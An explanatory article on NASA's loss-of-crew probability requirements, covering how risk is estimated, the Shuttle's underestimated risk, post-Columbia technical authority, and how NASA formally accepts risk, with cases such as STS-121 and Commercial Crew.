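# NASA's numeric loss-of-crew requirements and risk-informed decision-making in human spaceflight

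## What a loss-of-crew number is and what it can be used for

Loss of crew (LOC) is NASA's term for the death or permanent disability of one or more crew members on a space mission. NASA estimates the probability of LOC for the crewed vehicles it builds or hires, sets limits on that probability, and considers the estimate alongside other evidence before it lets people fly. The probability, written P(LOC), applies to one mission and is usually given as "1 in N". The death of one crew member counts the same as the death of everyone on board.

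The best-known figure, 1 in 270, or about 0.37% per mission, comes from NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station under the Commercial Crew programme. In an interview with Boing Boing (2011), NASA's Ed Mango said the figure covers the whole trip, from ascent through the stay in orbit to entry. An astronaut who flew three such missions would face a total risk of about 1.1%. At the same risk per mission, a programme that flew a hundred missions would have a 31% chance of losing at least one crew.

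Several bodies produce, check or dispute these figures. A programme office manages a vehicle's design, cost and schedule. The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at NASA headquarters oversees safety policy for the whole agency. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP), an independent panel created by Congress, gives NASA's Administrator and Congress a yearly assessment (Carreau, *Safety Panel Urges NASA To Address Future Human Spaceflight Risks*). NASA's Inspector General audits the agency from inside, and recently reported on the vehicles meant to put astronauts on the Moon in *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits NASA for Congress. NASA's technical authorities are engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the programme they check.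 A named official must formally take responsibility for any remaining risk, a step NASA calls risk acceptance.

### How analysts arrive at a figure

P(LOC) comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some NASA documents call a probabilistic safety analysis. NASA (2016) reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? To answer them, analysts typically draw event trees and fault trees (NASA, 2018). An event tree starts from an initial failure and follows it forward through the safeguards that may or may not work. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to the part failures that could produce it.

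To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a capsule carries a crew to a space station, stays docked for six months and returns to Earth under parachutes. Analysts find four ways the crew could die.

| Scenario | Calculation | Probability per mission |
|---|---|---|
| The rocket fails on ascent and the escape system does not save the crew | 1/100 × 1/10 | 0.100% |
| Debris damages the heat shield in orbit and the damage proves fatal on entry | 1/400 × 1/2 | 0.125% |
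| Both valves of the braking engine stick after undocking | 1/10,000 + 1/2,000 | 0.060% |
| The parachutes fail | 1/2,000 | 0.050% |
| Any of the four | sum | 0.335%, or 1 in 299 |

Adding the rows counts some missions twice, because two of the accidents could happen on the same flight. With probabilities this small, the error is about 0.0004 of a percentage point, which is small enough to ignore.

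Each valve sticks on 1 mission in 100, and either alone is enough to bring the capsule home. This is failure tolerance, which NASA (2023) defines as the ability to "sustain a certain number of failures and still retain capability". If the valves failed independently, both would stick on 1 mission in 10,000. But NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* uses a pair like this, similar in design and manufacture and working in the same environment, to illustrate common cause failure, in which whatever jams one valve may well jam the other. The analysts in the invented example put the chance of that at 1 in 2,000, five times the independent figure. The spare valve still greatly reduces the risk, but by much less than multiplying the two probabilities would suggest.

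For a designer the rows matter more than the total. Debris is the largest entry here, and engineers who halved it with better shielding would bring the mission to 1 in 367. Halving the parachute risk instead would only get them to 1 in 323. The real case looks similar: according to GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), the programme's own analysis showed that orbital debris had the greatest effect on the loss-of-crew value. (NASA's usual abbreviation is MMOD, for micrometeoroids and orbital debris, which takes in natural particles as well as man-made fragments.)

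Early in a design, many of the reliability figures in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are targets that teams have yet to meet. *PRA In Design* (Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu) reports on a 2009 workshop that NASA held with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One participant argued that a design-stage PRA is better understood as a way to allocate reliability targets among teams than as a plain forecast, since the total holds only if every team meets its target. Participants also heard that some past design-stage PRAs had missed design flaws that other reviews then caught. A PRA sums risk over a list of scenarios, so it leaves out any scenario that nobody listed. NASA calls the scenarios that analysts omit or underrate "unknown and underappreciated" (UU) scenarios.

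### Uncertainty and the use of the mean

The figure of 1 mission in 400 for debris piercing the invented heat shield is an uncertain estimate, based on a debris model, some measurements and the analysts' judgement. A PRA is supposed to carry that uncertainty through to its result. NASA's 2016 overview describes the method as Bayesian, meaning that a probability expresses a state of knowledge, which analysts revise as evidence arrives. The result is a curve over possible values of P(LOC), and its width reflects how uncertain the analysts are. A National Academies appendix shows such a curve for the loss of a vehicle.

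Suppose the analysts think there is a three-in-four chance that fatal debris damage has a probability of 0.05%, and a one-in-four chance that it has a probability of 0.35%. The average of the two, with those weights, is the 0.125% in the table. For the mission as a whole, the risk is then either 1 in 385 or 1 in 179, and the mean is 1 in 299. (The averaging has to be done on the probabilities. Averaging the Ns gives 333, which flatters the vehicle.)

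The human-rating rules, which govern whether a system is fit to carry people, require a space system to meet its probabilistic criteria "with a specified degree of certainty" (quoted in NASA, 2011). In practice, NASA normally compares the mean of the probability distribution with its limit. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) specifies mean estimates for missions beyond low Earth orbit. In its March 2015 requirements for Commercial Crew, NASA asked for a probability distribution with "a mean value no greater than" the limit.

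The invented capsule's mean risk meets a limit of 1 in 270, even though its analysts see a one-in-four chance that the true risk is 1 in 179. The capsule would fail a rule that required 95% certainty that the risk is within the limit. The mean is still stricter than the median, which here is 1 in 385, because a small chance of a very high risk raises the mean but not the median. A single "1 in N" doesn't show this uncertainty, and two vehicles with the same mean can differ a great deal in how much anyone knows about them.

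### Why flights cannot prove the number

It might seem simpler to fly the vehicle and count. If the chance of losing the crew on each flight is p, and the flights are independent, then the chance of n flights in a row without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no worse than p, the run must be long enough that a vehicle with risk p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

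n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270 per flight would take 808 flights without a loss. Even 50% confidence would take 187. A single fatal accident would raise the number needed for 95% confidence to about 1,280. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout, while real programmes keep changing their hardware.

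NASA initially ordered six operational missions from each Commercial Crew contractor. A vehicle with a 1 in 27 risk of losing its crew on each mission, ten times what the contract allows, would complete all six without a loss about 80% of the time. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle meets a limit of this kind, although a bad record can be strong evidence that it does not.

Youngblood and colleagues accept that it is impractical to validate predictions of very rare events against experience. They argue that engineers could do much more to check the model's predictions for subsystems and for combinations of failures. In the invented mission, showing with 95% confidence that a valve sticks no more than 1 time in 100 takes 299 trials without sticking. Engineers can run that many trials on a test stand, but test-stand trials cannot assure them that the list of scenarios is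 complete.

### Estimates, thresholds, goals and contract requirements

A "1 in N" risk can mean any of four things, which news reports often confuse. An estimate is the output of a PRA and describes what analysts believe about a vehicle. The other three are limits that people chose. A safety threshold is the highest P(LOC) that NASA will tolerate when it first acquires and flies a system. A safety goal is a lower P(LOC) that the system should reach over its life, through upgrades. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) calls these the "maximum tolerable" and "long-term targeted" levels of risk. A loss-of-crew requirement is a limit that NASA writes into a contract or programme document, and it need not match the threshold or the goal.

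Commercial Crew had several such limits at once. GAO found a contract requirement of 1 in 270 and an agency threshold of 1 in 150, which dated back to a May 2011 memo from the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. The programme's 2015 requirements document set a limit of 1 in 200. The rules for the calculation also differed. The agency's check against 1 in 150 would count the reduction in risk from using cameras on the station to inspect the docked spacecraft for damage, but the checks against 1 in 200 and 1 in 270 would not.

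Such rules can change an estimate by as much as the gap between the limits. If a newer debris model doubled the debris entry for the invented capsule, its estimate would go from 1 in 299 to 1 in 217, with no change to the hardware. The capsule would then fail a requirement of 1 in 270 but still pass one of 1 in 200. If inspections caught half of the dangerous damage in time, the estimate would return to 1 in 299. Anyone quoting a loss-of-crew figure therefore needs to give its assumptions, though press reports rarely have room for them.

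Different kinds of loss-of-crew figures are easily confused. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives a loss-of-crew threshold of 1 in 30 for the first Artemis Moon landings, from launch to splashdown, and compares this with "1-in-10 odds" for Apollo crews and an "actual" risk of 1 in 70 for the Space Shuttle. The Artemis figure is a limit. The Shuttle figure is close to the observed loss rate, since NASA lost two Shuttle crews in 135 flights. The Apollo figure looks like a retrospective judgement, because no Apollo crew died in flight. The comparison may still be informative, but a vehicle can turn out safer or more dangerous than its threshold, so it does not show that Artemis will be twice as dangerous as the Shuttle or three times as safe as Apollo.

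Under NASA's policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself make a vehicle safe enough. Dezfuli and colleagues argue that adequate safety also means being as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP), however safe the system already is. In *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"*, Everett (2026) counts a system as ASARP if any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate loss of performance elsewhere. If a cheap shield would cut the invented capsule's loss-of-crew risk from 1 in 299 to 1 in 367, the designers should fit it, even though the capsule already meets its limit.

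### Gates and targets

A loss-of-crew number can be treated as a gate, so that the activity stops if the vehicle misses it. It can also be treated as a target, which guides the design and brings scrutiny when the vehicle falls short, but doesn't determine whether the activity continues.

A risk-based decision depends on the calculated risk alone, while a risk-informed decision also weighs test results, engineering judgement, failure tolerance and anything else that bears on safety. NASA's stated approach is risk-informed. Bayt explains that a PRA rests on assumptions, so calculated values are "not by themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". Meeting the loss-of-crew requirement is one part of the case that officials examine before human-rating certification, the formal authorisation to operate a system with people on board.

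The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A risk-informed process can include a gate if missing the required number prevents a flight but meeting it is not enough to approve one. Bayt's argument concerns false reassurance, so it is a stronger argument against letting a good number approve a flight than against letting a bad number block one. The case against a blocking rule has to rest on other grounds, such as the fact that a change of debris model can suddenly move a vehicle's estimate across the threshold.

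NASA has not used loss-of-crew numbers consistently. The manager of Commercial Crew repeatedly told GAO that loss of crew works best as a design tool. Programme officials said that both contractors had added debris shielding to improve their values, which is the effect a target is meant to have. Under the 2011 memo, however, a breach of the 1 in 150 threshold would start a termination review of the whole programme. GAO called this a stricter application of the metric. It is the closest these documents come to a gate, though the review can end in a decision to continue. Contract requirements are binding because they use "shall", but NASA can grant a waiver, a written authorisation that releases a programme from a requirement, so they are not strict gates either.

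For missions beyond low Earth orbit, Bayt's rules use a "Safety Reporting Threshold". Reaching that level of risk has a milder consequence, which is that someone must notify the Administrator.

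## The Space Shuttle and the gap between estimated and actual risk

The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two of them killed all seven people on board, a rate of one loss per 67.5 flights. Challenger broke apart during ascent in January 1986, on the 25th mission, and Columbia broke apart during reentry in February 2003.

The Space Review's *Recalculating risk* reports a 2017 speech by Bill Gerstenmaier, then head of human spaceflight at NASA. He said that models from before the first shuttle launch put the risk of losing the crew between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, but that the actual risk on that flight was 1 in 12. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the difference. If every mission had carried a risk of 1 in 500, NASA would have had about a 3% chance of losing two or more crews in 135 flights, as it did. At 1 in 5,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 2,800.

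Early predictions varied widely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) plots several, including Wiggins's, which gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and Weatherwax's, which gave 1 in 35. But NASA had largely lost interest in such calculations because, as Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) recount, risk analysis during the Apollo programme had produced such a low probability of mission success. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that NASA stopped the analysis to avoid public concern and ended up with a needlessly risky Shuttle design.

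Shuttle engineers relied instead on qualitative methods, such as examining how each part of the vehicle could fail. These methods turned up many hazards. However, according to Hamlin, Canga and colleagues in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, the methods gave NASA no way to add the hazards up and no reliable way to rank them.

### What managers and engineers believed

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, gives estimates of the chance of disaster ranging from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

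Engineers also disagreed among themselves about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' operating history. They had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems engineers already knew about. Because this method doesn't need a list of failure scenarios, it is useful for failures that such a list would miss.

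To estimate the reliability of the solid rocket boosters, a range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought that special care might bring a mature rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and the Shuttle's two boosters roughly doubled the risk on each flight. NASA officials argued that the earlier rockets had been uncrewed and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

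Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments. On several flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. After one of these flights, officials noted that the erosion was only a third of a radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

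Officials also had a mathematical model that predicted the depth of erosion. Its makers had fitted a curve to data from a similar material, but some data points lay at twice the curve's value. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible, even before considering other uncertainties. Managers treated every flight that returned with damaged seals as evidence that the next one would be safe.

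### Reconstructing the risk of past flights

Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts tried to estimate the risk that earlier crews had actually faced. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, started from the Shuttle's then-current PRA, to which almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and others had contributed. The analysts picked flights that followed important events or redesigns. For each one, they changed the model to match the Shuttle as it was on that date, putting back defects that had since been removed. They then recalculated the total risk, using what they had since learned about how dangerous those defects were.

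| Flight or period | Estimates from the time | Reconstructed risk |
|---|---|---|
| First flight, 1981 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Challenger's last flight, 1986 | Engineers: about 1 in 100. Managers: 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| Last years of the programme | 1 in 85 (2009) | 1 in 90 |

The risk appears to have risen slightly after the earliest missions. One likely reason is that the first four flights carried crews of two with ejection seats, which later crews did not have.

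Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than falling steadily with each flight, as engineers often expect of a new machine. It barely improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not fixed the main sources of danger, such as a defective joint. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues, which would take it from 1 in 10 to roughly 1 in 17. Other improvements followed. Then, in the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the external fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris began to hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%. Hamlin also found that risk could rise when NASA gave up safety margin to get more performance.

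Groen (2011) points out in *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* that these steps describe changes to the vehicle and leave out changes in what analysts knew. A vehicle can become safer while its estimated risk rises. In July 2005, as NASA prepared to fly again after Columbia, The New York Times (2005) reported that the agency's risk estimate was about 1 in 100, more than twice the figure from before the accident. A spokesman attributed the increase to a better understanding of the craft. According to the later reconstruction, the Shuttle had become safer. Its estimated risk rose because the old estimate had been too low.

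The reconstruction fits the early record reasonably well. NASA lost one crew in the first 25 missions. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the expected number was two or three, and the chance of losing one or none was about 27%. This is weak confirmation, since the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model.

The same problem affects a comparison in the 2009 assessment. Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their mean estimate of 1 in 85 (90% range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123) agreed well with the flight record, which then stood at two losses in 129 missions, or 1 in 65. That record combines flights with very different levels of risk. If the risk on early missions really was 1 in 10, a lifetime average is a poor check on an estimate of the Shuttle's risk in 2009.

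Hindsight can also help show how much of the original error came from dangers that nobody appreciated. Benjamin and colleagues took the reconstructed list of scenarios for the first flight and replaced the entries for booster failure and ascent debris with the low values from late in the programme, as if neither accident had happened. They did the same for later flights. By this method, Challenger's crew faced about five times the risk that a detailed assessment would have shown in 1986. The curve they fitted to the known risks starts at 2.2%, or 1 in 45, and falls only to about 1 in 50 by Challenger's last flight.

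So a careful sum of the known hazards would have shown a risk about ten times higher than the most cautious figure in Gerstenmaier's range, and about 2,000 times higher than the managers' figure. The underappreciated hazards multiplied the risk by another five, which suggests that most of the managers' error came from not adding up the known hazards.

But that conclusion probably makes PRA look more accurate than it was. Benjamin and colleagues removed only the lessons of the two accidents and kept everything else NASA had learned over 30 years. Their curve implies a known risk of about 1 in 80 in 1998, whereas an actual limited-scope assessment that year gave 1 in 234.

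### Random failures and flawed designs

A random failure happens when one part breaks while others like it keep working. Engineers can use a test stand to measure how often a part fails, and they can fit a spare. A design flaw is present on every flight, and whether it kills anyone depends on the conditions. A spare may not help, because the same conditions can affect both parts. Each booster joint had two O-rings, one behind the other, but the cold on the morning of Challenger's launch stiffened both.

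NASA knew about O-ring erosion before Challenger and about foam falling off the tank before Columbia. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore class both accidents as underappreciated scenarios rather than unknown ones. In each case, a failure in one part of the vehicle damaged another. Hot gas from a booster joint burned into the fuel tank, and foam from the tank broke open the leading edge of the wing. Testing one subsystem at a time is unlikely to reveal such interactions, and testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions often enough to find them would cost too much. A list of Shuttle lessons from NASA (2013) includes O-ring sealing and the way foam breaks off among the cases where computer models had not matched reality.

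Software is an especially clear case, because code doesn't wear out and all its errors are design errors. Feynman examined how NASA and its contractors checked the Shuttle's flight software and rated the work as of the highest quality. Even so, *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a potentially fatal error that was on board for nearly every mission up to Challenger's last. It would have cut off fuel to the jets that steer the Shuttle, but only if a worsening engine emergency fell within a window of about 1.5 seconds. The backup software could not have saved the crew. Engineers found the error in March 1986, while the fleet was grounded. NASA's risk model did not originally include flight software, and NASA added it partly because of Orr's analysis. The reconstruction then put the risk of a fatal software failure at 1 in 600 on the first flight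 and 1 in 4,400 by the programme's last year.

Groen, who worked in NASA's safety office, concluded that most of a new vehicle's risk comes from designs not yet validated in flight, and comparatively little from random failures. Many of the accident scenarios arising from such designs cannot be modelled explicitly, so the office later looked at reserving part of the tolerable risk as a margin for them.

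Knowing about a flaw may not be enough to fix it. NASA had worked on the foam problem for more than two years when Discovery launched in July 2005. During the launch, a half-kilogram piece came off a part of the tank that had not been among the mission's top expected risks. It missed the orbiter. Wayne Hale, the Shuttle programme manager, told a conference that December, "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss" (SpaceNews, 2005).

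### Ranking risks

Defenders of PRA reply that its main value is in showing which known risks matter most, even when the total risk estimate is wrong. Hamlin argues that NASA could not have cut the Shuttle's risk considerably without understanding what drove it. Dezfuli and colleagues stress how incomplete these models are but still credit them with directing effort to the most important known problems.

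In the 2009 assessment, ascent debris fell from the largest single risk, at 1 in 250 in the previous version, to the third largest, at 1 in 840. Half of the reduction came from measures to reduce foam loss, and half from giving crews ways to inspect and repair damage in orbit or to wait for rescue. Orbital debris became the largest risk, at 1 in 277, or nearly a third of the total. Tests after Columbia had shown that the wing panels were more fragile than engineers had thought. That alone would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from orbital debris, but inspection, repair and rescue offset the increase. The analysts found that about 40% of the risk came from damage that a crew could in principle deal with before re-entry, so they recommended better inspection cameras.

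Ranking designs by calculated risk omits any scenario missing from the model, just as the total risk estimate does. Gerstenmaier defended loss-of-crew figures as a way to compare designs, but he also described how such a comparison can go wrong. Adding a backup system lowers the calculated risk, but it also makes the vehicle more complex, and the backup may interact with other systems in ways the model leaves out. The design with the lower calculated risk could then be the more dangerous one. He also urged NASA to study close calls on its new vehicles, because it had too often ignored them on the Shuttle.

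## Who accepts the risk after Columbia

During Columbia's last flight, engineers who feared that foam had damaged the left wing asked three times for pictures of the orbiter in space, but managers cancelled the requests or did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. The board noted that engineers had had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

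GAO's 2018 audit of Commercial Crew reviewed the Columbia board's organisational findings. The board had found that minority opinions struggled to rise through the hierarchy. Some people held posts in both a NASA centre and the programme, which confused who was responsible for what. Some staff meant to oversee the Shuttle worked inside the programme and risked becoming too familiar with it to judge it well.

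These findings also matter for risk calculations. By 2003, Shuttle managers were treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights. Whoever decides that damage is routine also influences which scenarios analysts take seriously, so leaving that decision to the wrong people can distort a risk estimate.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Only this authority could have granted waivers from technical requirements. It would also have decided which events counted as anomalies and independently verified that each Shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to directly control the Shuttle's safety staff.

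### Technical authority

NASA responded by setting up the technical authorities. Shivers's *NASA Space Safety Standards and Procedures for Human Rating Requirements* describes them and the programme managers as having separate reporting lines to the Administrator. The senior officials for engineering, safety and health each delegate the role to people who work alongside individual programmes.

NASA's arrangement is weaker than what the board proposed. The board would have given an independent body the sole power to grant waivers, whereas at NASA the programme's own manager accepts the risk and the technical authorities say whether they agree. The argument for NASA's version is that the manager controls the money and the design, and so is the person who can reduce the risk. A safety official who took over such decisions would also become responsible for the programme's problems, and might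 then need an independent check. The drawback is that a technical authority can object to a decision but cannot block it.

### How NASA accepts a risk today

Three sets of NASA Procedural Requirements (NPRs) govern the process. NASA's index of directives gives an expiry date of April 2027 for NPR 8000.4C, on risk management. The dates for the other two have passed. NPR 8705.2C, on human-rating, was due to expire in July 2025, and NPR 7120.5F, on managing space flight programmes, in August 2026. NASA (2024) also issued a one-year interim directive for NPR 7120.5F. NASA often revalidates a directive instead of replacing it, so a lapsed date does not mean that the rules have changed.

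NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (NPR 8000.4C, 2022) gives the fullest account of who must do what. It assigns each decision to one named person, because a committee cannot be held accountable in the same way.

| Who | Part in accepting a risk |
|---|---|
| Programme or project manager | Makes the decision, signs for it and sets out the reasons |
| Technical authorities | Sign to record whether they agree |
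| The crew's official spokespersons and supervisors | Consent to the risk on the crew's behalf |
| The next manager up | Receives a report of each acceptance, and takes over the decision if a technical authority refuses to concur |
| NASA's Administrator | Sets the overall attitude to risk in human spaceflight, and consents on behalf of the general public |

In the invented capsule example from earlier, a new debris model put the estimated risk of losing the crew at 1 in 217, which misses the requirement of 1 in 270. Suppose the programme manager wants to fly anyway.

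The manager has to show that the programme has done everything practical to reduce the risk. Better shielding that halved the debris risk would bring the capsule back to 1 in 299, so the manager would need to explain why fitting it was impractical. The written case must also give the assumptions behind the decision, any constraints such as schedule, and an evaluation of the total risk. NASA uses loss of crew as its example of a risk that analysts must add up for some decisions.

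Managers agree in advance with the level above them which risks they can accept on their own authority, and they have this discretion as long as the performance requirements are being met. The capsule misses its requirement, so this manager cannot accept the risk alone and must either pass the decision up or get the requirement changed. Relaxing a safety requirement itself counts as accepting a risk.

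The loss-of-crew number is used here to determine who accepts the risk, not as a gate or a design target. A capsule that misses the limit can still fly, but the decision moves from the person closest to the schedule to someone more senior. How much protection this adds depends on whether the more senior official also has better judgement.

The technical authorities then state whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. A technical authority who concurs that the risk is acceptable agrees that the decision strikes the right balance between safety, mission success, cost and schedule. The authorities are not responsible for cost or schedule, which is what the board wanted for its engineering authority, but they still have to weigh both.

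The astronauts' official spokespersons and chain of supervisors must formally agree to the risk on the crew's behalf. This helps because an astronaut who has trained for years to fly would find it hard to refuse. It also makes the quality of the consent depend on how much these representatives know about the risk, including any disagreement over it.

Even if everyone concurs, the manager must report the decision one level up, because several individually acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one. The manager must also periodically review the assumptions, including the debris model.

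The same procedure covers many decisions that nobody describes as accepting a risk, such as cancelling a promised test. It also covers flight readiness reviews, because deciding to launch means accepting everything that remains unresolved. When NASA takes delivery of a contractor's vehicle, it also takes on any risks the contractor has accepted, and NASA's own technical authority must evaluate the evidence independently. This provision matters more now that companies design the vehicles.

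Human-rating also requires its own approvals. In the version of NPR 8705.2 that Shivers describes, the engineering, safety and health authorities must endorse the certification package at five milestones, from the system requirements review to the operational readiness review. Overall authority belongs to NASA's Associate Administrator, who ranks just below the Administrator and Deputy Administrator.

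### How a dissent reaches the Administrator

Someone at NASA who disagrees with a decision can say so and still support it, or they can ask for a formal dissent. The two sides then write up the dispute together, listing the facts they agree on, each side's reasoning and what each recommends, and take it to the next level of management. If the dissenter is unhappy with the ruling, they can appeal again, as far as the Administrator.

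Most employees can choose whether to start this process, but NASA requires a technical authority who refuses to concur with a risk acceptance to take the decision one level up. This guards against the safety official registering a doubt and the work going ahead anyway. It also spares the official some of the embarrassment of going over a colleague's head.

The procedure guarantees only a hearing by someone more senior. The person at the top is responsible for NASA's schedule and budget as well as its safety, and there is no one higher within NASA to appeal to. Disagreements over Starliner in 2024 tested the procedure again, but an earlier Shuttle flight shows its limits more clearly.

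### The launch of STS-121

The foam that Discovery shed in July 2005 came from a long ramp that shielded cables and pipes on the outside of the fuel tank. NASA removed that ramp before the next flight, STS-121. It kept more than 30 smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, which covered the brackets holding the pipes and cables to the tank. These ramps were there to prevent ice from forming on the cold metal, because falling ice could also damage the orbiter.

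The ice-frost ramps had also shed foam on earlier flights. NASA had classed the possible consequences as catastrophic and judged such an accident "probable" over the life of the programme. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and chief safety officer Bryan O'Connor both recorded "no-go". They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying.

Shuttle managers had an engineering argument for waiting to redesign the ice-frost ramps. Removing the long ramp was already a major change to the tank's aerodynamics, and they preferred to see how the tank behaved in flight before making another. They also had not yet found a replacement they trusted. A hurried redesign could have replaced a familiar hazard with a new one, a reasonable worry given how often the Shuttle's risk had risen after well-meant changes.

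Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator, heard both sides and decided to launch. He had to finish the space station before the Shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, and he argued that a long delay would create dangerous schedule pressure later. He accepted that NASA might lose an orbiter to foam, and said he would probably end the programme if it lost another one. But he thought the crew could survive, because they could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found damage they couldn't repair, shelter on the space station until another Shuttle came to collect them.

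That fallback made the risk of losing the crew lower than the risk of losing the orbiter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foam had a 1 in 100 chance of damaging Discovery too badly for it to return, and that inspection, shelter and rescue would save the crew four times out of five. The chance of losing the crew to foam would then be 1 in 500. One person could reasonably approve the flight based on the risk to the crew while another rejected it based on the risk to the orbiter.

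The result of such a calculation would depend mostly on the four-in-five figure, though, and that figure would be hard to test. Inspectors might miss the damage. The station could support the extra people for only a limited time, and the rescue Shuttle would have to launch on a tank with the same type of ramps, exposing a second crew to the hazard that had stranded the first. Inspection, shelter and rescue would not help if debris destroyed the orbiter on the way up.

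Scolese and O'Connor did not take the matter further. In a joint statement after the review, they repeated that NASA should redesign the ramps first, but said they did not think the problem threatened the crew's safe return. They added that the Administrator had heard their views and that NASA was accepting the risk knowingly. Scolese became NASA's Associate Administrator the following year, and O'Connor ran the safety office until 2011.

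Griffin overruled NASA's two most senior technical officials on STS-121, but their statement shows that the three men largely agreed about the crew's safety, as distinct from the orbiter's. The case is therefore little evidence of what would happen if both officials believed that a crew was likely to die.

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later, but a single flight does little to settle who was right about the risk. NASA later redesigned the ice-frost ramps.

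The process had clearly improved since Columbia. In 2003 the engineers' concern never properly reached the people who could have acted on it, whereas in 2006 the objectors signed a "no-go" and the person who overruled them gave his reasons in public. It is less clear whether the board would have been satisfied. It had wanted an independent authority to verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and under that arrangement two refusals from the technical side might have been enough to ground Discovery.

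### Commercial Crew's safety official

Technical authority also loses much of its value if the person who holds it works for the programme. GAO found in 2017 that the organisation developing NASA's Orion capsule and its rocket had given technical authority for both engineering and safety to people who worked for the programme. In 2018 it found the same arrangement in Commercial Crew.

The programme's safety technical authority was also its safety and mission assurance manager. As manager, he helped to set safety priorities and assign staff within the programme's cost and schedule, but as technical authority he was supposed to assess the same issues independently. Whenever the programme recommended certifying a vehicle, he would have endorsed the recommendation in both roles.

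NASA officials defended having one person do both jobs, saying that it saved money and meant that the technical authority knew the programme well. His performance reviews, and his reporting line as technical authority, were outside the programme's chain of command. Boeing and SpaceX were designing the vehicles, so he was already at some distance from the design decisions. He said that if he felt torn between safety and cost or schedule, he would discuss the decision with his management.

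The last point deserves some weight, because an independent outsider who doesn't understand a vehicle can still miss the danger. The others are less convincing. Separate performance reviews protect an official from retaliation, but they don't do much to make criticising a plan he helped make less awkward. Talking to management about a conflict works only if he notices it, and the Columbia board worried that familiarity makes people stop noticing.

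NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance told GAO he had great confidence in the official, but acknowledged that the conflict was inherent in the arrangement. He said in December 2017 that he intended to separate the roles, but he had not done so by April 2018. NASA then accepted GAO's recommendation and expected to finish the change by the end of August 2018.

The same official was responsible for checking both vehicles against the 1 in 200 limit. He planned to use the newer debris model, which made the test harder to pass, so this choice does not suggest that his programme post had made him lenient. GAO objected to the structure, and its objection would apply even to a scrupulous official. People outside the programme have a harder time deciding how far to trust a number that depends on many judgements when the person checking those judgements also has a stake in the schedule.

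### The reorganisation of 2026

*A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (2026) announced that NASA's Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also become chief engineer. The mission directorates, which run NASA's programmes, would now report directly to the Administrator. NASA (2026) said that combining the two posts would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions".

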